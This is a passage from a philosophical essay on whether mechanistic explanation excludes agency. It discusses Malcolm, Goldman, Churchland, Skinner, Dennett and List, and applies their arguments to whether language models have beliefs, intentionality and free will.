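The compatibilist needs more than correlation. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, but barometers don't cause storms. The man's desire might likewise be a by-product of the neural state that moves his legs, a view called epiphenomenalism. Malcolm rejects this view because it would make the link between intending and doing purely contingent. There could then be a world in which everyone always did what they intended not to do, which he thinks is absurd. Williamson defends Malcolm's side in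 the thesis *Mechanism and Rationality* (1988), and charges Goldman with epiphenomenalism. Williamson makes the same charge against Dennett's view that intentional explanation is a useful way of predicting a system.

This charge has force if desires and brain states are merely correlated, but it is much weaker if the connection is closer. Low pressure in a tyre consists in the way molecules hit the wall, and is not a by-product of it. If wanting a hat likewise consists in the brain being organised in a certain way, the desire isn't something extra that needs its own effect on the legs. Philosophers still dispute whether desires are like this, and Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, allows both a mechanical and a purposive explanation only if one depends on the other or is incomplete. Goldman's reply therefore shows that Malcolm's conclusion doesn't follow, but it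 doesn't prove that desires cause actions.

### Actions, movements and the electric door

Some philosophers deny that the two explanations compete. A. I. Melden, whom Malcolm quotes, held in 1961 that causal laws explain bodily movements while reasons explain actions, so that the causes biologists study are irrelevant to understanding an action. On this view, the neurologist explains why the man's leg rose, and anyone who knows about the hat can explain why he climbed. *Mechanism and purpose* defends the related position that explanations by mechanism and by goal are each complete and that neither can replace the other without loss.

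Malcolm agrees that neurological and purposive explanations in a sense explain different things, but he denies that they are independent. In his example, a man turns a doorknob and the door opens. If a hidden electric device, unconnected to the knob, opened the door at that moment, the man did not open it. If a second device turned the knob, independently of his hand, he did not turn the knob either. He can still say that he moved his hand. But the neurological theory completely explains that movement without regard to his intention, and Malcolm concludes that if we believed the theory, we should stop saying that he moved his hand.

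Malcolm is right that Melden separates the two explanations too sharply. "He climbed to get his hat" would be false if wanting the hat made no difference to whether his legs moved, so the intentional explanation implies something about the movement. But the door example doesn't show that the explanations conflict. Long points out that finding a mechanism behind the door's opening doesn't rule out that the man opened it. We would also have to show that nothing he did was connected to the mechanism. In the case of the hand, nobody has shown that the neurons were disconnected from his wants and decisions, and they may be the same neurons that he wants and decides with.

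Long describes a case that really is like the electric door. An experimenter blocks the nerves to a man's finger and implants radio receivers in his arm so that she can move the finger by remote control. She asks him to raise the finger whenever a red light comes on. When the light comes on, she makes the finger rise, and he is sure that he raised it. He is wrong, and we know this by tracing the cause, which ran through the experimenter's transmitter and bypassed his nerves. If we had traced it from his eyes, through the parts of his brain that hold the instruction, and down to his finger, we would have confirmed that he raised it. Long concludes that agency needs a complete physiological account of the right kind. A gap in the account would leave open whether someone else was moving the man, or whether his movements had no cause.

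The same distinction answers an example of Williamson's. We see a man's arm go up and assume that he is signalling to a waiter, until a neurophysiologist tells us that an epileptic discharge raised it. We then stop calling it an action. Williamson can't see why a longer and more complicated physical story should lead to a different verdict. The verdicts can differ because the discharge would have raised the man's arm even in an empty room, whereas an ordinary signal depends on his seeing a waiter. A longer story could show that dependence, which would support the view that he was signalling.

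Malcolm's last example is a small boy running after a ball. He imagines a technician who can predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the changing states of his nervous system, without considering where the ball is. The technician might also control the boy by altering those states. But in the ordinary case, the boy's nervous system changes because light from the ball reaches his eyes, and if the ball had rolled the other way, he would have run the other way. The example is disturbing because the technician can make the boy run wherever the technician chooses, but an ordinary nervous system has no such controller.

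In a postscript, Malcolm wrote that he was "not entirely convinced" of his position that one sequence of movements could not have both a complete neurological explanation and a complete intentional one. He did not believe he had proved it, and he hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of compatibility.

### Whether a theory of the brain must leave out purposes

Malcolm took his account of what "intend" means from Charles Taylor's 1964 book *The Explanation of Behaviour*. According to Long, Taylor agreed there that a complete explanation without purposes would show that behaviour was not really purposive. Taylor's example was a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. But he thought that only evidence could decide whether human behaviour has such an explanation, and that there was not yet enough of it.

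Taylor (1985), in *How is mechanism conceivable?*, asks whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanistic. He describes two conflicting convictions. There seems to be no limit to what body chemistry and neurophysiology could explain about us, and we naturally assume that their explanations will be mechanistic. Yet a complete mechanistic account of behaviour alarms people because of what it would show about them.

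Taylor's question separates two features that Malcolm builds into his theory: it completely explains our movements, and it contains no purposes. If scientists found that they could not explain the brain without the idea of a goal, their theory could be complete and still contain purposes. Malcolm's argument would then not apply to human beings, even if it were otherwise sound. But this is only a possibility, and a compatibilist doesn't need it, because Goldman's reply works even against a theory with no purposes. It also doesn't help with a computer, since engineers can already describe every step of a program without mentioning a goal.

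### Asserting that mechanism is true

Malcolm finally argues that nobody can consistently assert mechanism. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so if mechanism rules out all intentional acts, nobody could assert it if it were true. Nor could anyone accept it on rational grounds. Something might cause a person to say "mechanism is true", but the person could not have a reason for saying it.

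The earlier argument covers only things that people do for a further purpose. Someone can rock in a chair intentionally without any purpose, so extending the argument to all intentional acts requires another premise. Malcolm argues that intentional activities include things done for a purpose, even when the whole activity has none. A man who paints a wall for no reason still dips his brush in order to paint. If nobody did anything in order to do something else, there would be no painting or any other intentional activity. Malcolm says he can't prove that there would then be no intentional acts of any kind, but he finds it highly plausible.

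Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen list Malcolm among a series of philosophers who argue that determinism undermines itself when someone asserts it. Malcolm's conclusion is limited. He finds a contradiction in "mechanism is true and someone asserts that it is", but he says that mechanism itself is not contradictory and that the world might have contained only creatures whose movements such a theory explained.

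Malcolm compares someone who asserts mechanism with a man who asserts that he is unconscious. Somebody else can truly say that the man is unconscious, but nobody could truly assert mechanism. A closer comparison is "nobody has ever said anything", which was true for most of the Earth's history, though nobody could have truly said it then. A claim can therefore be true even if asserting it would make it false, and Malcolm accepts that his argument doesn't show that mechanism is false.

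The argument also does not support the claim that mechanism excludes intentions, because that claim is one of its premises. A compatibilist who asserts mechanism thinks that her assertion is both a physical process and an intentional act, so she does not contradict herself by making it. The difficulty arises for someone who accepts mechanism and agrees with Malcolm that it excludes intentions, as an eliminativist about all systems does.

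### The same argument applied to a computer

A page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi extends the argument to machines. Its premises are that every machine behaviour has the equivalent of a complete neurological explanation, that such an explanation excludes an intentional one, and that behaviour is autonomous only if an intentional explanation of it is true. It follows that no machine acts autonomously. "Autonomous" here means directed by the agent's own goals and beliefs, so the argument would rule out agency and reflective autonomy in machines, but not operational autonomy.

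The argument assumes, for both people and computers, that if what something does can be completely explained without mentioning purposes, then it has no purposes. Someone who accepts this can infer, from the fact that people have purposes, that no such explanation of them exists. They can also infer that a computer has no purposes, because what it does can be explained that way. Both inferences are valid, so a person could consistently use the same assumption to defend human agency and to deny that machines have any.

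Our evidence about computers differs from our evidence about people, so it is reasonable to start from different premises about each. Engineers can record every operation of a computer, nobody has a complete theory of the brain, and most of us are surer that we have aims than we are of any theory in neurology. But none of these facts is evidence for the conditional, so someone who rejects it for Goldman's reason can accept them all without drawing any conclusion about the computer.

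The argument about assertion doesn't separate people from computers either. Malcolm saw that a speaker could escape the paradox by saying that mechanism is true of everyone except himself, which Malcolm considered a form of solipsism. The paradox therefore gives each speaker a reason to exempt only himself, which leaves his neighbour in the same position as the computer. Separating all humans from all computers requires evidence that the human body is not a complete causal system, a physiological claim that experiments could count against. Williamson accepts this commitment. He holds that intentional action requires physical indeterminism and something like an agent who causes things to happen. Malcolm thought that scientists ought in principle to be able to confirm a complete neurological theory.

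If they did confirm one, anyone who believed the conditional would have to give up either human purposes or the conditional, and I expect most people would give up the conditional. If they would abandon it once it counted against people, they should not rely on it against computers now. The asymmetry is therefore a difference in starting assumptions, and it becomes an argument only if the conditional has independent support.

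Williamson offers some support for this argument by comparing us with machines. He says we don't regard clocks, missiles and computers as agents because blind mechanistic causes produce their behaviour, and that a complete theory of human behaviour would show that such causes produce ours too. But we can also deny that a clock is an agent because, like the Watt governor, it responds to very little and in very few ways. Long instead denies that Taylor's mechanical dog is an agent because it is not a subject of experience. Whether or not Long is right, his reason doesn't depend on the dog having a mechanism.

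Goldman's reply also applies to machines. Suppose a chess program moves its rook to prevent checkmate, and a complete log of its operations gives sufficient conditions for the move. The move could still depend on the program's goal. If that goal consists in how the program scores positions, a program with a different goal would have scored them differently and might well have made another move, leaving a different log. So a complete log doesn't rule out a goal, but it doesn't establish one either unless someone can find something in the log that functions as a goal.

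## Eliminativism: the view that agency drops out once the mechanism is known

Someone who agrees with Malcolm that a complete mechanism excludes purposes, but is surer of the mechanism than of the purposes, should conclude that the man on the ladder never wanted his hat. This is eliminativism about all systems, but philosophers also use the word for other views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* calls Baron d'Holbach, who denied free will in 1770, an eliminativist about free will, and distinguishes his view from the more recent denial that certain mental states exist. Some writers on AI defend the narrower claim that human beings are agents but present AI systems are not, because we know how the systems work. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

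### Whether anyone has beliefs and desires

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, which he called folk psychology, is a theory, and quite probably a false one. We use it when we say that Anna left the party because she wanted to catch her train. He thought that such explanations rely on rough laws. One is that if a person wants something, believes that an action will bring it about and is able to take that action, they will take it, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another strategy.

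This is almost exactly Malcolm's principle about the man and his hat. Churchland denied that such laws are true because of what their words mean, and compared them to the gas law. Physicists describe a gas with numbers for pressure and volume and relate them by arithmetic, just as we describe people with propositions, such as "the last train goes at eleven", and relate those by logic. If folk psychology is a theory like any other, it could be as wrong as the old belief that the heavens turn around us every day.

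Churchland had three complaints about folk psychology. First, it leaves a great deal unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, memory and how anyone catches a ball on the run. It does especially badly with learning. It treats learning as storing and handling propositions, but an infant first has to learn how to do that. Second, it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and we apply it to fewer things now than when people explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Third, it doesn't connect with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing into a single account of the human animal, and beliefs and desires have no place in it so far. Churchland concluded that folk psychology was a serious candidate for elimination, and said the evidence did not yet support anything stronger.

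Folk psychology doesn't explain sleep, but this is less damaging than it looks, because it is still the best way to predict everyday behavior, such as that Anna will be at the station before eleven. Churchland himself called our success at predicting one another remarkable. Folk psychology may also have stopped changing because it already serves its practical purpose. Its isolation from neuroscience is a more serious objection, but one that depends on how future research turns out.

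Churchland's main opponents were functionalists, who hold that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. A functionalist can say that discoveries about neurons give us no reason to doubt that beliefs exist, just as discoveries about springs give us no reason to doubt that mousetraps do. Churchland replied with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists explained the shininess of metals by a spirit called mercury. When chemistry arrived, a stubborn alchemist could have protected this bad theory from refutation by saying that having the spirit was only a functional state, namely the disposition to shine, to melt when heated and so on.

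The story shows that functionalism can't guarantee that beliefs exist, but it doesn't show that beliefs are like the alchemists' spirits. Chemists dropped the spirits because nothing in the new theory matched them, whereas physicists kept temperature after explaining it by the motion of molecules. So discovering a mechanism can vindicate an old category or eliminate it, depending on the mechanism. Churchland's argument therefore relies on a prediction about what neuroscientists will find, since the fact that the brain is a mechanism isn't enough to support his conclusion.

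Critics accuse Churchland of refuting himself, much as Malcolm accused anyone who asserts mechanism. They say a sentence is only noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so nobody could state eliminative materialism if it were true. Churchland answers with an analogy he took from Patricia Churchland. Someone in the seventeenth century could have argued that if a man who denies vital spirit is right, he has none himself, so he must be dead and saying nothing. This argument assumes that people need vital spirit to be alive, which is the point in dispute. The critics similarly assume that meaning depends on beliefs. The analogy answers the charge of contradiction, but eliminativists still have to explain meaning without beliefs, as biologists eventually explained life without vital spirit.

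Agency might survive even if Churchland were right. A bacterium swims towards glucose without believing anything, and some philosophers count it as an agent. Churchland imagined that neuroscientists would replace beliefs with much more complex states, and some of those could still guide a person towards food or a train. We could no longer explain Anna's departure by her belief about the timetable, but perhaps we could still say that she was pursuing something. Churchland held machines to the same standard, since he expected that people would eventually build intelligence that was artificial but real.

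### Skinner and the environment

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner was ready to drop the inner agent without waiting for neuroscience. His central idea was operant conditioning, in which behaviour becomes more likely when it is followed by a certain kind of consequence, called a reinforcer. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he used this idea to redescribe mental states. On his account, a man who believes that a floor will hold him has walked across it safely many times and so readily does so again. The man may feel confident, but Skinner thought this feeling was a by-product that did not explain why he walked. Similarly, Skinner held that a person wants something if he acts to get it when the occasion arises, and that no feeling of wanting makes him act. Boden reports that Skinner's principles implied that the environment, not "autonomous man", is in control.

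Skinner also argued that inner causes are often empty explanations. We say that a man behaves as he does because of his philosophy, but we inferred the philosophy from his behaviour. Skinner was right that this can be circular, but it isn't when the inferred state predicts something new. For example, if Anna believes that the last train goes at eleven, she will probably warn a friend who is taking the same train, and she may stay longer if someone shows her a later one.

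Skinner explained the effect of words on behavior by a forgotten history of reinforcement. For example, a person who has learned on frozen lakes to tell safe ice from dangerous ice will walk out confidently when told the ice is safe. But events from years ago can affect the walker now only through some change they left in him. Skinner's account of how such changes come about gives us no reason to deny that one of them is a belief.

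### People who act but do not deserve blame

Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, make the much more modest claim that nobody is ever morally responsible in the sense of "basic desert". Someone who deserves blame in this sense deserves it simply for having done wrong, whether or not the blame will improve them or deter anyone else. Caruso and Pereboom argue that people lack the control over their actions that this requires, and Pereboom is known for comparing ordinary people with people whom neuroscientists have manipulated.

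Caruso and Pereboom keep almost everything else. They accept that people act intentionally and make decisions, and that an action can reflect who someone is, so they can call Einstein an original thinker even though he claimed no credit for his work. They also think we can ask a wrongdoer, "Why did you decide to do that?", because the question addresses his ability to weigh reasons. Suppose a driver runs a red light to get to a party and hits a parked car. They can say that she decided to do it, that it was reckless, and that she should pay for the damage and change, and they deny only that she basically deserves to suffer for it.

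Such a sceptic therefore denies much less than Churchland or Skinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* lists both Skinner and Pereboom as sceptics about responsibility, but only Skinner wanted to do without the agent.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky is harder to classify. In *On free will or the lack thereof*, Sapolsky (2022) complains that courts ask whether a person intended an action but ignore where the intention came from, which he compares to judging a film after seeing only its last three minutes. He assumes here that the person had an intention. If he is right, that counts against blame, but it gives no reason to think that the person did not act.

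In a review of Sapolsky's 2023 book *Determined*, Fischer reads Sapolsky as also denying that we are active agents, since Sapolsky writes that we are nothing more than the biological and environmental luck that produced us. If that reading is right, Sapolsky needs a further premise, because having a long history doesn't stop something from being a decision.

Sapolsky points out that people stopped blaming epileptics for their seizures once they understood the causes, and he expects the same to happen with all behaviour. Fischer, who thinks free will is compatible with determinism, calls this a hasty generalisation. He argues that epilepsy excuses someone because it is a different kind of cause from those behind ordinary practical reasoning. Sapolsky also says that he would accept free will if someone showed him a neuron whose behaviour owed nothing to its biological past. Fischer replies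 that such a neuron might fire at random, which would give nobody control. Christian List's view implies that a neuron is the wrong place to look, because he takes choice to be a fact about the level at which we describe agents.

### Keshet's argument about language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends a version of the claim about AI alone. His conclusion concerns moral responsibility, and he reaches it by denying that large language models have the kind of agency that responsibility requires. The argument has five steps:

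1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can answer for.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most large language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
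5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog and means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he thinks language models are like the thermometer.

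Keshet relies partly on two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding them. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could have any meaning of their own if a system connects them only to other symbols. Some models now also take in images or sound, but Keshet cites evidence that they still rely mostly on text and often describe things that are not there.

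The title of his paper refers to the random draw that picks each token of a model's text. The probabilities in the draw come from scores that the network gives to the possible tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend an unpleasant truth, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. If many people asked the same question, about three in ten would get "no" and the rest "yes", although the model itself had not changed between users. Keshet is right that choosing requires an author who stands behind the result, and that randomness doesn't supply one.

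But the point about sampling does little to support Keshet's conclusion. An operator can remove the randomness by setting the software to always take the token with the highest score. Keshet would still say that the model does not choose, so his conclusion can't depend on the random draw. The draw also happens after the network has computed the probabilities, and if any part of the system weighs reasons, it is that earlier computation. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two flats has usually already rejected many others.

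### Whether the mechanism or the definition does the work

Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised and says that his account is consistent with compatibilism, so on his view a complete mechanism doesn't exclude agency. He also writes that the operation of these models is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings", which sounds like an argument from mechanism, but his argument depends on the second step, which requires states that mean something to the system itself.

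In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) shows that whether a machine counts as an agent depends heavily on what agency is taken to require. Under one definition, which Dai takes from List and Philip Pettit, an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A robot arm qualifies if a vision-language model directs it to move a bowl to the sink. Dai's alternative, "volitional" agency, requires actively making decisions in accordance with internal desires. Dai says that AI is not an agent under that definition, although the robot arm's mechanism is the same in both cases.

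A demanding definition may be the right one for moral responsibility. Keshet then needs evidence that language models fail to meet it, and much of what he offers further describes the mechanism. For example, he says that because statistical correlations govern models' behaviour, models don't respond to reasons. This assumes that a statistical process can't also be a response to reasons, which his opponents dispute.

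Models' behavior gives Keshet better evidence. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, and he thinks it cannot reconcile the two. If he is right, this counts against its having commitments. But people are inconsistent about promises too, and researchers could test his claim by showing a model both answers and seeing whether it settles on one and keeps to it.

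### Training on a model's own outputs

Keshet's description of training is fair for the first phase but leaves out a later one. He says that models learn to predict the next token of existing text, that they always see the real preceding words instead of their own output, and that training involves no sampling. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a later phase for commercial models, in which people or other AI systems rate responses and developers adjust the model to make good ones more likely.

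Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, use reinforcement more directly. DeepSeek described the method in its 2025 paper on the model R1. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. In a simplified version, each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. If three of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 3/8. Training then makes each correct answer more likely, with a weight of 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 3/8.

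Sampling is therefore part of how such models are trained, and they learn from the consequences of their own outputs. This is close to what Skinner meant by operant conditioning. It undermines Keshet's claim that training captures only the statistical regularities of language, because a fluent but wrong answer earns no reward for correctness.

Training a model with rewards doesn't show that it has intrinsic intentionality. Keshet can reply that people chose the reward, and he already discounts methods that select among a model's answers by an external score. But a dog that learns to sit for biscuits is also responding to rewards that someone else chose, and we don't conclude that nothing means anything to the dog. The external source of the reward therefore doesn't settle the question, and Keshet's argument still depends mostly on his requirement of intrinsic intentionality.

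### Stochastic parrots

The best-known argument from training comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who in 2021 described language models as "stochastic parrots" that combine words according to statistical patterns without regard to meaning. They argued that a model's text expresses no intention to communicate, partly because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

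Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies. Human thought also involves a lot of pattern recognition. Representing the world may be a good way to predict words, since some grasp of physics helps predict the next word of a physics textbook. Models have also acquired abilities that nobody trained them for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Interpretability researchers have found structured representations inside them.

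The reply about prediction is the most important, because it removes the supposed conflict between predicting words and representing the world. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, and some evolved sight and memory as a result. The reply about new abilities is weaker by itself, since a defender of the parrot view can always say that the model has found a subtler pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

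### Fragile behaviour and causal history

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two general ways of arguing that language models have no minds. One starts from fragile behaviour. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but is no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that she had memorised the answers. Critics suspect the same of a model that solves a puzzle but fails when the wording changes slightly.

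Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of inference in principle, but they point out that a failure can have other causes. Models had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. This is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died, saying "that boy is my son", and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when the story said the boy's mother had died instead. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's.

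These comparisons show that an isolated failure doesn't prove that a system can't reason. A bad enough pattern of failures could still be strong evidence that it can't, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept.

The other kind of argument appeals to causal history, either the model's training or the process that produces its output. Some critics say that next-token prediction already explains everything the model writes, so there is no need to posit mental states. Others, including Bender and her colleagues, say that the causal history rules them out because the model lacks something that mental states require. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could have learned to represent what people think and want, particularly when its training rewards responses that people prefer.

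The argument that mental states are superfluous succeeds only if explanations with and without them compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation without them is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that either condition usually holds. "It predicted the next token" is true of everything a language model writes, so it doesn't help us predict which problems the model will solve. If a model passes a test of whether it can tell that a character in a story has a false belief, and we explain this by saying that it can work out what others believe, we can predict that it will pass similar tests, and we might be wrong. The next-token explanation may be simpler, but it is much less informative because it fits every possible result.

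They use an argument from parity to answer the claim that mechanical explanations compete with explanations in terms of reasons. A description of a woman's neurons includes no reasons either, but most of us don't infer that she had none. If "it only multiplies matrices" shows that a model has no beliefs, then "her neurons only fire" should show that she has none. A critic of AI must either explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in the model but not in the woman, or become an eliminativist about everyone and accept that people have no beliefs either.

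Grzankowski and colleagues allow that some explanations do compete. Human writing is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model trained on it would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its reports of feelings are therefore poor evidence that it has them.

The parity argument is also purely defensive. Reasons don't appear in the equation for the Watt governor, and we don't conclude that the governor has any. Grzankowski and colleagues go further only for relatively undemanding mental states. They think ascribing beliefs and desires to a language model can be legitimate if these are simply internal states with the right content and causal role, but they are more cautious about rational deliberation and moral agency. Keshet could therefore be right that language models are not morally responsible, even if they have beliefs and desires in this limited sense.

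### What an eliminativist about AI alone must add

To escape parity, the eliminativist has to name something that agency requires, and show that people have it and AI systems lack it. Our knowledge of how the systems work can't be the difference, just as reading the loan program's log couldn't change what the program was. Skinner did tie agency to what we don't know, but anyone who wants to still count people as agents has to reject his view. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 1* (2021) quotes his remark that the existence of autonomous man "depends upon our ignorance".

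Intrinsic intentionality would be a difference of the right kind if there were a way to test for it. Keshet's thermometer example suggests a test, which is whether a system can be mistaken and not merely faulty. Suppose a model states something false, checks it and corrects itself. If Keshet counts this as a fault followed by a repair, he has to say what would count as a mistake by a model. If nothing would, his conclusion comes from his definition and not from a discovery about how models work.

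A body and senses are easier to check for, but engineers can add them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a Google system that combines a language model with a robotic limb and can pick up a bag of potato chips on request. Others, such as the biologist Johannes Jaeger, say only self-producing systems act for themselves, which would exclude the robot too.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious difficulty for the view that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the variety. The second suggestion needs careful testing, because almost any helpful answer could count as an attempt to please. Researchers can measure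 instability, but it comes in degrees, and an eliminativist who relied on it would have to recheck the argument whenever a more stable model appeared.

Learning how a system works can sometimes show that it is not an agent. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that looked for keywords and put the user's words into ready-made sentences. It could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" A user who thought it was trying to comfort her would have good reason to change her mind after reading the program, because nothing in it represented her troubles or aimed at relieving them. Her conclusion would not threaten human agency, because it would depend on what she found in the program and not on the mere fact that ELIZA had a mechanism. An eliminativist about language models needs a similar finding, that nothing inside them plays the role of a belief or a goal.

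## Compatibilism: choice as a fact about the level at which agents are described

Compatibilists can agree that learning how ELIZA works shows that it isn't an agent, but they deny that the same is true of everything that can be explained mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Daniel Dennett and Christian List both defend it by arguing that choice, like the parting of Boden's flock, belongs to a higher level of description than the mechanism.

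### Why a mechanism seems to displace a purpose

Suppose a man never says the word "father". He otherwise seems normal, and is surprised that he can't say it. A psychoanalyst suspects that he unconsciously hates his father, and a sceptical neighbour suspects that he has made a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds that a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain stops him from saying the word. Nobody would then keep looking for his reasons for avoiding it.

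Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, uses a case like this to introduce a principle he rejects, "the mechanistic displaces the purposive". According to this principle, a mechanical explanation of a person's movements makes any explanation by beliefs and desires false. Malcolm's conclusion about the man on the ladder is an example. Dennett couldn't reply that mechanism might be wrong, because he believed, in a phrase that *Tropism and Equivocation* quotes, that "mechanism is here to stay".

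His reply starts from the different ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. Suppose its opponent has carelessly left her queen where the computer can take it.

- Someone who takes the physical stance works out the next move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.
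- Someone who takes the design stance knows the program and works out what it will do with this position, assuming that the machine runs as its designer intended.
- Someone who takes the intentional stance asks what a sensible player would do with the information the computer has, and predicts that it will take the queen.

If the program is a good one, all three people make the same prediction. Only the last assumes that the computer plays sensibly, but the other two don't assume that it plays foolishly. Dennett illustrates this with a desk calculator. Someone asks whether it will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, so you multiply the numbers yourself and say yes. He then tells you that his wife designed it and is no mathematician, or that he has just dropped it. You can no longer assume that the machine calculates correctly, so you have to examine the blueprints or the damage. But if you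 find that it is bound to print 108, you haven't found a fault in its arithmetic.

Dennett thinks the displacement principle is tempting because we rarely look for a physical explanation of behaviour unless something has gone wrong. We then blame the mechanism for what was really a failure of reason. The lesion case fits this account well, because no argument or bribe would have got the man to say the word, whereas either could have persuaded an ordinary person who was keeping quiet.

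Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1957 that if giving someone a new argument can change what he does, then no prior physical cause can have been sufficient for his action. Dennett answers that hearing an argument is a physical event, which moves the eardrums and then changes the brain, so arguing with the man would have changed the causes of his behaviour. The way a cause works also matters. A person who jumps when you creep up and shout "flinch, please!" in his ear has not obeyed you, because the noise alone would have made him jump. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* adds that we want our decisions to follow our reasons very reliably, and that deterministic mechanisms might make them do so.

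### The wasp that checks its burrow

Dennett concedes that the worry about mechanism has some truth in it. A female *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect, and then drags the cricket inside for her grubs to eat. This looks like careful planning, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, as one wasp did forty times.

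An engineer could give the wasp a routine for displaced crickets and another for an experimenter's next trick. Dennett argues that however many routines the engineer added, some situation would still defeat the wasp. The same is true of any finite mechanism, so if people are mechanisms, they too must respond stupidly in some situations. He concludes only that people are imperfectly rational, which was already well known.

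He also thinks the wasp example is misleading because the wasp's mechanism is so simple. A short mechanical explanation, such as that of a knee jerk, shows that a movement wasn't an action. If a physiologist instead produced twenty volumes of fine print about how a man's brain controls his behaviour, we couldn't draw the same conclusion without reading them. This answers the displacement principle but leaves open what to look for in the volumes. Length alone can't be enough, since a full account of a thunderstorm would be long too.

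Dennett called anything an intentional system if people can successfully predict it from the intentional stance. He said that this success didn't depend on whether the system really had beliefs or intentions, and he didn't claim to have shown that the chess computer really has beliefs. He also denied that the intentional stance brings any moral commitment. For example, a hunter may work out where a tiger will go by asking what he would do in its place, and still shoot it.

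### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further than Dennett did in 1973. He sets three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentional states are difference-making causes of what it does, so that its actions vary with its goals and beliefs.

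List thinks judges already use something like this standard. They hold a person responsible for a planned crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking, and they don't ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature or chose his own upbringing. Nobody can do either, so a court that required them would have to acquit everyone.

In List's view, a system meets the conditions if we have good explanatory reasons to describe it that way. He takes this method from Dennett but treats the success of the interpretation only as evidence that the conditions are met. Dennett later wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system by definition. Agency would then depend on how well an interpretation works, which List expects many readers to find too subjective. He compares a successful interpretation to a driving licence, which indicates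 that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity is just a successful explanation.

The change matters because evidence can mislead. If two programs behave identically but work differently inside, Dennett's definition gives no reason to call only one of them an agent, whereas List can say that one merely looks like an agent. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, calls him a pragmatist, but the label fits the advice in *Can AI systems have free will?* on how to identify free will better than it fits his view of what free will is.

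The argument for the first condition is that many AI systems are easier to understand as having goals and representations than as running low-level algorithms. List cites work in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found single neurons in language models that reliably encoded places and dates. This is evidence of representation, but not of desires. List's argument for alternatives is different. An economist who explains why a shopper bought apples assumes that the shopper had other options, compared them and picked one. Explaining an action by its goal therefore presupposes a choice, so anyone who explains a machine this way also assumes that it has alternatives.

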